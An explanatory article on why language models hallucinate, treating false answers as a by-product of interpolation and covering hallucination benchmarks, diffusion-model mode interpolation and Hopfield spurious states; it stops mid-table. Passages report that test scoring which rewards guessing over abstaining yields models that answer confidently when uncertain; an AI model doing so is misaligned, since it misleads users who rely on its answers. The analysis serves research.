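# Hallucination in language models as a side effect of interpolation between learned representations

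## What does it mean to call hallucination a side effect of interpolation?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, continues a piece of text. Sometimes the continuation is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call this a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

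The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's model Llama named a thesis about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of those titles, though all three are plausible for a dissertation in Kalai's area of computer science.

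A neural network can respond sensibly to a sentence that never occurred in its training data because it treats the sentence much as it learned to treat similar ones. Interpolation here means producing an output for a new input by blending what the network learned for similar inputs. One explanation of hallucination is that the network also interpolates when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. On this view, hallucination is a side effect of the same process that lets the network answer other unfamiliar questions correctly.

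### From a prompt to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer string.

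Inside the network, each position in the text has a representation: a list of numbers, or vector, that encodes the token there together with its context. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design for large language models. At layer $\ell$ the vector $h$ becomes

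$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward update comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector (LN) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

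$$p(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L).$$

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering every score by ten would not change these probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. So even if every candidate scores poorly, the network still produces probabilities that add up to one, and the program still picks a token.

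Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its matrices. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right],$$

which is the average, over texts $x$ from the training distribution $p$, of the negative logarithm of the probability $\hat p(x)$ that the model gives to the text. In the textbook's example the loss on the next token is 0.82 if the text really goes on with "all" and 2.53 if it goes on with "that". Training nudges the parameters so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, the network receives only examples of fluent language, with no label that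 marks a statement as true or false.

This stage produces a base model, which can answer questions to some extent because answers often follow questions in its training text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on rewards for good responses. Post-training is the natural stage for a model to learn abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". The version of DeepSeek-V3 that produced three birthdays was such an assistant, and it had an explicit instruction to abstain when it lacked the answer.

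### Which errors count as hallucinations

A broad definition of hallucination covers any fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its training data or prompt. By this definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. A blind guess at Kalai's birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, but a correct guess would have no more support than the three wrong ones had.

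The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation research it came to mean anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and only later did it cover factual errors in general. They illustrate the resulting confusion with a prompt that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance what they treat as the truth (a document, a database, the world) and which source takes precedence when sources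 conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

The interpolation argument is mainly about hallucinations that contradict facts about the world, rather than those that contradict the prompt. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the second kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. This is partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that spells the word out letter by letter before answering gets the count right. For the first kind, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The prompt didn't contain the answer, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

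*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, separates inconsistency with the training data from factual error in general. An answer that was correct at training time but has since gone out of date is wrong, but by this definition it is not a hallucination. The distinction suits the interpolation argument, which doesn't explain errors that a model faithfully repeats from an old or mistaken web page, because those errors come from the page itself.

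### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Inputs that are similar in meaning or use get similar representations.
2. The network's output varies smoothly with the representation, so a small change in the vector makes a small change in the probabilities.
3. Whatever the prompt, the model must emit some text.
4. Where the training data are plentiful, they fix the answer. Where they are sparse, the neighbours decide it: the network falls back on what it learned for nearby representations.
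5. The neighbours came from fluent text, and the missing fact was not among them.

The answer will therefore be fluent and, unless the neighbours happen to share the missing fact, false.

A prompt asking for Kalai's birthday should get a representation close to those of prompts about other computer scientists and to those of the many sentences in which a date follows "was born on". From these the network has learned that a day and a month belong in this place. But the dates all differ and none of them is Kalai's, so interpolation gives the form of the answer without the correct date. If the prompt had asked what language Kalai publishes in, the same process would yield "English", because nearly all the computer scientists in similar prompts publish in English, and nobody would call that answer a hallucination.

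One premise is that similar inputs get similar representations. This is what one would expect from the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of "difficult" and "hard", which both appear near mentions of steep hills and decisions. A network can predict the surroundings of both words efficiently by giving them nearly the same vector.

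Smoothness is less certain. The equations above consist of sums, products and exponentials, so they have no jumps, but a function without jumps can still be very steep. The network has to be steep in places, because a model that gives the correct birthdays of two famous physicists must produce quite different outputs for two quite similar inputs. The argument holds only if the network is steep where it has learned individual facts and gentle in the gaps between them, which depends on the mathematics of the fit.

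A language model must emit text, but this alone does not explain why it gives a false answer, because "I don't know" is also text. The model outputs a false date when that date is more probable than an abstention. This seems likely in a base model, since a sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date. In an assistant, it depends on what the developers rewarded.

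A recent paper comes close to the argument in technical language. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) measures the error on a prompt $z$ as

$$\ell(z) = \left\lVert P(\cdot \mid z) - P_\star(\cdot \mid z) \right\rVert_{TV},$$

the total variation distance between the model's distribution over continuations, $P$, and the ideal one, $P_\star$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of continuations. As in the interpolation argument, trouble arises when the model passes through regions of representation space that the training data support only weakly. The paper's culprit, however, is a reliance on "shortcuts", patterns that are frequent in the training text, and a frequent pattern need not be a near one. DeepSeek-V3 may have produced 1 January simply because that date is common in writing of all kinds. If so, frequency did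 the work and Kalai's neighbours had no part in it.

### The blurry JPEG

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the argument in his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The Xerox machine had scanned the page and compressed the file by storing only one copy of regions that looked alike. The three labels looked similar enough that it stored one and printed it three times. Because the wrong numbers were legible, the error was harder to notice than a smudge would have been.

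Chiang then imagines compressing all the text on the web to fit on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. An algorithm could do this by keeping the statistical regularities and discarding the wording, but it would then have to reconstruct an answer to each query. In this picture, hallucinations are compression artefacts like the room labels. Lossy compression often relies on interpolation, which Chiang describes as "estimating what's missing by looking at what's on either side of the gap". For example, an image program replaces a lost pixel with the average of the pixels around it.

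The essay's example of ChatGPT interpolating is a passage about losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Chiang places it between two points in "lexical space". The passage is a good pastiche, not a false answer to a question, so the essay discusses interpolation and hallucination together without giving a case in which a language model's interpolation produced a false fact. The photocopier comes nearest, but it did not average. The mean of the three areas is 17.55, which appears on neither the plan nor the copy. The machine reused a stored neighbour unchanged. Both operations fill a gap from nearby material, but reusing a neighbour produces a fact that is true of somebody else, while averaging produces a mixture that may not be true of anyone.

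On the day the essay appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) summed up its analogy as compression that uses "grammatically correct interpolation to fill back in the missing gaps". A week later, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, objected to the analogy and compared the model to orange juice concentrate instead. In the post's account, training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and generation adds randomness back. The two analogies differ on how a model produces a birthday it is missing. Chiang's implies that the date comes from something near the gap. If the model is concentrate, the date is a fresh random draw, and there is no reason to look for a particular neighbour it came from.

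### Predictions and rivals

If the interpolation argument is right, false answers should resemble true facts about neighbours. The invented dissertation titles do, and so do three chatbot replies reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. This resemblance is weak evidence, because every plausible falsehood resembles something true. A proper test has to measure nearness inside the network and then check whether the false answer comes from the nearest entities or merely from the most common ones.

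Errors should also increase where data are sparse. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since both recur throughout the training text. Sparse data do no harm, though, if there is a rule to learn. Chiang observes that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator, which would also get the missing sums right. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no such rule. OpenAI compares learning them to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no algorithm could do. Errors should therefore be worst where data are sparse and the answer can't be inferred from patterns in other facts. However, explanations that don't rely on similarity predict the same pattern, so finding more errors on rarer facts would not distinguish them from interpolation.

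A more distinctive prediction is that hallucinations come from the same mechanism that produces correct generalisation. A model can correctly name a book's author even if that exact question never occurred in its training, because it has learned from other questions about authorship. If interpolation produces both correct and invented answers, a change that makes a network generalise more from similar inputs should increase both. If an experimenter could remove the inventions and leave the correct inferences intact, hallucination would not be a side effect of interpolation, or would at least be an avoidable one.

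Three other explanations don't depend on similarity, and any of them could also be true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala argue that the errors come from fitting a distribution, because a base model whose probabilities match how often it is right must hallucinate some arbitrary facts, whatever its architecture. The second explanation, already implicit in Chiang's overfull server, is limited memory. A model with too little room for every fact in its data loses some and replaces them with plausible text. The third is training rewards. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who tune and select models by their test scores end up with models that guess.

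## How often do current models hallucinate, and what do the rates count?

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate depends on the denominator. The 10 wrong answers are 10% of all the questions, 14% of the 70 it answered, and 25% of the 40 it did not get right.

The three rates also respond differently to changes in the test or the model. Suppose the examiner drops 30 questions as too easy, all of which the model got right. Wrong answers then rise from 10% to 14% of all questions and from 14% to 25% of answered questions, although the model is no worse. They remain 25% of the questions the model did not get right, but this rate is very sensitive to guessing. If the model guessed wrong on 20 of the questions on which it had abstained, the rate would jump from 25% to 75%.

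### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, calculates its hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model did not get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. An automated system used academic and industry sources to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer. The system revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was narrowed to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the test difficult.

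The model answers from memory, with no documents or web search. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the answer against a reference. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are

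$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The model with 60 right and 10 wrong would have an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 25% and an index of 50. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate and an index of zero. Its index would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three scored above zero.

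In those first results, GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Accuracy and hallucination rate can add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had a much lower hallucination rate of 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right, so it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions. Haiku gave fewer false answers than Grok 4 overall, but a larger share of the answers it gave were false (about 58%, against 50% for Grok 4, leaving partially correct answers aside).

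Jackson and colleagues compare answers with authoritative sources, not with the model's training data. Their rate therefore includes errors that a model repeats from a mistaken web page, and they count a lucky guess as a correct answer.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's methodology page. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version, added new ones and corrected others. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, where the original paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models have a lower index (now called the net score) on version 1.1 simply because the easy questions are gone. Version 1.1 also has a public portion, but models do about equally well on its public and private questions, so there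 is little sign that they have memorised the published answers.

### The latest results

The table's figures come from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published scores. The column for answered questions ignores partially correct answers.

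| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answered questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈13% | ≈57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | ≈21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈5% | ≈7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48% | ≈2% | ≈4% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra (max) also gives a false answer to 50% of the questions it doesn't get right. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model, 67, because there are so few questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives a false answer to more than half of those. The leaderboard labels Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, a fallback mechanism could pass questions flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8, and did so in about 8% of tasks across all the company's tests. Some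 of the answers credited to Fable 5.2 may likewise come from another model.

In a November press article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, a much lower figure. That matches the leaderboard's 4% for Carbon at its medium setting; the rate at its high setting is 11%. But the 4.2% is a share of the questions Carbon did not get right. Voss also reports that Carbon answers at least 45% of questions correctly. That leaves at most 55%, so its false answers at the medium setting make up no more than about 2.3% of all questions.

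Newer models don't always have lower hallucination rates. Carbon gets ten percentage points more of the questions right than Argon, but at the high setting the rate rose from 4% to 11% of the questions not answered correctly. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from Fable 5's 65.4% to 67.2%, while its rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points as shares of all questions, so the index did not change. Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on the index than its predecessor, even though its rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the rise to the model being more willing to answer when uncertain.

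Very small models can have very low hallucination rates. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the first version, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current leaderboard, at 8%. A model with very little knowledge can get a low rate if it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

### Checking claims against their citations

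Many people use chatbots for longer answers than a date or a number. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

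For the first three subjects, a program splits each answer into separate claims, searches the web for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, an older factual test, for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only that the reference was real would have missed the error.

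The rate for these subjects is the share of claims that were hallucinated, among those the program could extract and check. Abstentions contain no claims and aren't counted, so the rate is similar to a share of answered questions. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one. The overall average therefore combines shares of claims with a share of responses.

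| Hallucination rate | Legal (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical (claims) | Programming (responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

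Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9% without search. The developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures can't be compared with those for Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. They do show how much web search helps, and where it doesn't. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's wrong references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is still high. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the rate of unsupported claims was 51.6% even with search. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

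Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate tended to rise with each round in the subjects that require citations, but it fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### Why one model can have very different rates

Developers publish their own error rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% from OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, measured without web browsing on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. But on HalluHard's research questions, also without search, 87.3% of the claims by GPT-5-thinking, a model in the same family, failed the check.

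Much of this gap comes from differences in the questions. LongFact deals with well-documented topics. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the model has to reproduce details that may appear only in the full text. Older tests have become less useful partly because their questions are too easy for models with web access. SimpleQA (2024) asks short questions with one undisputed answer, and GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of them right. That is close to the highest meaningful score, because about 3% of the questions are faulty. TruthfulQA (2022) measures how often models repeat falsehoods that people believe, which is a different problem from inventing a missing fact.

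How a benchmark treats abstention can reverse the ranking of models. On HalluHard, larger models do better, with the average rate falling from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. On AA-Omniscience, some tiny models have among the lowest rates. A small model can lower its AA-Omniscience rate by declining to answer, while abstaining on HalluHard only leaves fewer claims to check. AA-Omniscience's instructions also encourage the model to abstain, whereas HalluHard's ask it for citations.

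Measured hallucination rates also depend on the judge. Fan and colleagues compared their automatic judge with two human annotators on just over 120 claims from ten answers. It agreed with the humans' consensus on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases. SAFE, an older judge that reads only search-result snippets, agreed in 81.8%, and the two humans agreed with each other in 92.5%. With so few claims, the six-point difference between the judges is only seven or eight verdicts. A gap of a few points between rates from different judges is weak evidence of a real difference.

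### From a rate to a cause

A hallucination rate counts false or unsupported outputs, regardless of their cause. A wrong birthday counts as one error whether the model gave a similar person's birthday, gave a common date, or repeated a mistake from a web page.

The AA-Omniscience results show that missing knowledge is not enough to produce a hallucination. Gemini 4 Argon fails to answer about 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 5.5, yet it gives far fewer false answers. Interpolation might still explain which false answer a model gives, but why it answers at all needs a separate explanation, and training rewards are an obvious candidate.

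A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models hallucinated more about the obscure works and abstained more often on the invented ones. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the interpolation argument, in which a model should do worst where it has learned nothing. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work, unlike an invented one, leaves enough of a trace in the training data for a model to attempt a guess. The experiment recorded only whether the models answered, not whether their false answers resembled facts about similar works.

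## How can interpolation produce something false?

"Interpolation" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. In geometry, a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points, meaning it is a weighted average of them. In research on image generators, mode interpolation means that an output lands between two modes, the regions where the training data cluster. In the argument about language models, interpolation means prediction by similarity, in which a network blends what it learned for similar inputs.

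Three training points on a line, at 1, 2 and 9, illustrate how these meanings of interpolation differ. A point at 1.5 is inside the hull and close to the data. A point at 5 is also inside the hull, but in the gap between two clusters. A point at 10 is outside the hull, yet a predictor that works by similarity still gives it roughly the answer it learned for 9.

### Almost every new point lies outside the hull

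In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In many dimensions, new points almost never land in it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that one more point falls inside their hull tends to

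$$1 \ \text{ if } N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and every two extra dimensions nearly double it.

Real data may not fill all their dimensions. Photographs, for example, may lie on a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues tested this case with points along a curve, which has only one dimension of its own, and found that new points were just as unlikely to fall inside the hull. The likelihood depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

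Looking at a network's representations instead of the raw pixels doesn't help much either. ResNet-18, an image classifier, encodes each picture as 512 numbers. When the researchers kept 10 of these numbers at random, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. That share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well they generalise. This rules out the geometric meaning as an account of what networks do, but not prediction by similarity, because a point outside the hull still has nearest neighbours. It doesn't rule out mode interpolation either, because the theorem is about where genuine new data fall, not where a model's outputs fall. A model can still produce the exact average of two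 training images. If anything, the theorem suggests that such an average would be unlike real data.

The claim that models can only recombine their training data is about what they can achieve, which is a separate question from why they make errors. AI systems settled long-open mathematical problems in 2026, and those results contradict the claim.

### Crossing a gap takes room

Smoothness alone can make a generator produce something false. Suppose a simple generator turns a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 into an output $g(u)$. All real data lie either below 1 or above 9, leaving a gap of width 8 between the two modes. If $g$ is continuous and produces outputs in both modes, it must also produce every value in the gap.

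If the slope of $g$ is never more than $L$, crossing the gap takes a stretch of inputs at least $8/L$ long. For $L = 40$ this is 0.2, so at least 20% of uniformly drawn inputs give an output that resembles nothing in the data. A slope of 400 would reduce the minimum to 2%, and only a jump in $g$ would reduce it to zero.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general version for networks that turn a random vector into an image in a single pass. To reproduce two equally common bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters exactly, with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network needs a maximum slope of at least

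$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{\lVert m_2 - m_1\rVert^2 / 8\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the bound is about 7 when the centres are 4 apart and almost 3,000 when they are 8 apart. Developers often limit the steepness of such networks to keep training stable, but this puts more outputs in the gaps.

### Image generators that draw the impossible

Diffusion models appeared to avoid this problem. They start from pure noise and remove it in many steps, and many gentle steps can add up to a steep map. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models reproduced separate clusters even though their networks stayed fairly smooth.

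*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that diffusion models can interpolate between groups of training examples and produce samples unlike any of them. The researchers trained models on Gaussian clusters in one and two dimensions, and some samples landed in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. They also trained a model on artificial images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it sometimes drew two of the same shape. The blending takes place in the model's representation space, so each shape in such a picture can still be sharp. Hands with the wrong number of fingers are a more familiar example.

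Their explanation concerns the score, which is what the network in a diffusion model learns:

$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of the data after adding noise at level $t$. The score points in the direction in which the probability of the noisy image $x$ increases fastest. Halfway between two clusters, the true score changes direction abruptly, but a network learns a smoother change. The learned score then pushes a sample in the gap too weakly towards either cluster, and the sample may still be there after the last denoising step.

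Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out the effect exactly for two training points, at −1 and 1. With an unsmoothed score, every sample to the right of zero ends at 1 and every sample to the left ends at −1. Smoothing replaces the jump at zero with a slope, whose gentleness depends on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A sample at $x$ then ends at

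$$\frac{x}{1-\delta} \ \text{ if } |x| \le 1-\delta, \qquad \pm 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $\delta = 0.5$, a sample at 0.2 ends at 0.4 instead of 1. Chen trained small networks with a penalty on large weights, and they learned scores very close to this smoothed form.

Chen wanted to explain why diffusion models can be creative. A model with the exact score of its training set would only reproduce the training images, so it would make nothing new or false. The two training points alone don't determine whether the sample at 0.4, which lies between them, is an error. It is another shade if the points are two shades from a continuous range, but it may be nonsense if they are two separate kinds of thing.

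*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos et al., 2025) makes the same distinction for pictures of hands. Blending two skin tones gives a realistic hand, but blending two finger positions may give one with six fingers. At each step, the paper's method uses a classifier to pick the most likely class for the unfinished image, then pushes the image towards that class. This sharpens the score only between classes. On images that should contain only one type of shape, the method removed 74% of the hallucinations without affecting the score for the shapes' positions. On hands, it removed about 45%.

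In images, an experimenter can remove many false blends and keep useful ones, which counts against the idea that the two are inseparable. However, someone first had to choose classes that shouldn't mix, such as triangles and squares. There is no comparable shortcut for an arbitrary fact, since one would already need to know Adam Kalai's birthday to rule out pairing him with 3 July.

Smoothing may not be the whole cause. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, compare two ways of running the same trained network on a grid of 25 clusters. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM does not. DDIM left more samples in the gaps between clusters, and taking smaller steps didn't eliminate the difference. They prove that a sample first moves quickly towards the line between its two nearest clusters and then travels along it. At the midpoint, the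 two clusters pull equally in opposite directions. A sample that arrives very close to the midpoint moves away so slowly that it may not reach either cluster before sampling ends, unless fresh noise pushes it away.

The proof assumes the exact score, so a sample can get stuck without any smoothing, but this doesn't mean that many samples would. As Ashiq and colleagues note, the two methods have the same distribution at every noise level under the exact score, and the true distribution has almost no probability in the gaps. Triaridis and colleagues also report that Aithal's team saw no mode interpolation when it used the true score for Gaussian clusters. Errors in the learned score, which DDPM's noise helps to correct, therefore probably explain much of the difference that Ashiq's team measured with a trained network.

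Other researchers have tried to close the gaps between representations. Many image generators work on compressed representations and then decode them into pixels. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, a 2026 paper on such representations, argues that a model hallucinates less if its representations form one connected region without gaps, because a point between two images then still decodes to a plausible image.

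### Blended memories in older networks

Researchers knew of a similar error decades before diffusion models. A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, stores patterns in the connections between units that are each either +1 or −1. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, the network updates its units until it settles, ideally on the original. But it can instead settle on a spurious state, which *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) defines as a stable state that the network never learned.

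Some spurious states are blends of stored patterns. *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* describes one in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. If the patterns begin + + −, + − + and − + +, the blend begins + + +, which matches none of them. For random patterns, the blend differs from a given pattern only where both of the others do, so it agrees with each of the three on three quarters of the units. The number of such states grows roughly as $3^p$ for $p$ stored patterns, which would give about 59,000 for ten patterns.

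It is uncertain how well this precedent applies to modern networks. *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* finds that evenly weighted blends are almost never stable when the units respond gradually instead of switching between two values. But *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) proves that blends can also be stable in newer versions of the Hopfield network, provided the number of stored patterns stays within certain limits.

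Some spurious states are useful because they capture what many related patterns have in common. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) finds spurious states in diffusion models just as the models begin to move from copying their training data to producing new samples. The paper doesn't claim that these states are blends, and a later work on the same theory, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), adds that they have not been shown to cause generalisation.

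### Confidence without nearby data

The similarity meaning of interpolation also has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a predictor has learned the answers $y_i$ to some questions, and a new question has similarity $s_i$ to each of them. It gives each known answer the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly it favours the closest match. If the answers are numbers, it outputs their weighted average, $\sum_i w_i y_i$. If they are words, it treats the weights as probabilities and picks one.

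Suppose a predictor has learned that one novelist is French, another Belgian and a third Chilean. Someone asks about a fourth, whose similarities to these three are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the predictor gives "French" a weight of about 73%, "Belgian" 27% and "Chilean" 0.2%. If every similarity were 0.5 lower, the weights would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so the predictor's confidence need not fall with distance from the data.

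However, it can fall if distance also shrinks the differences, or if the predictor has another option whose score doesn't depend on the neighbours. In the last two rows of the table, that option is "I don't know", which has a fixed score of 0.5.

| Similarities | French | Belgian | Chilean | "I don't know" |
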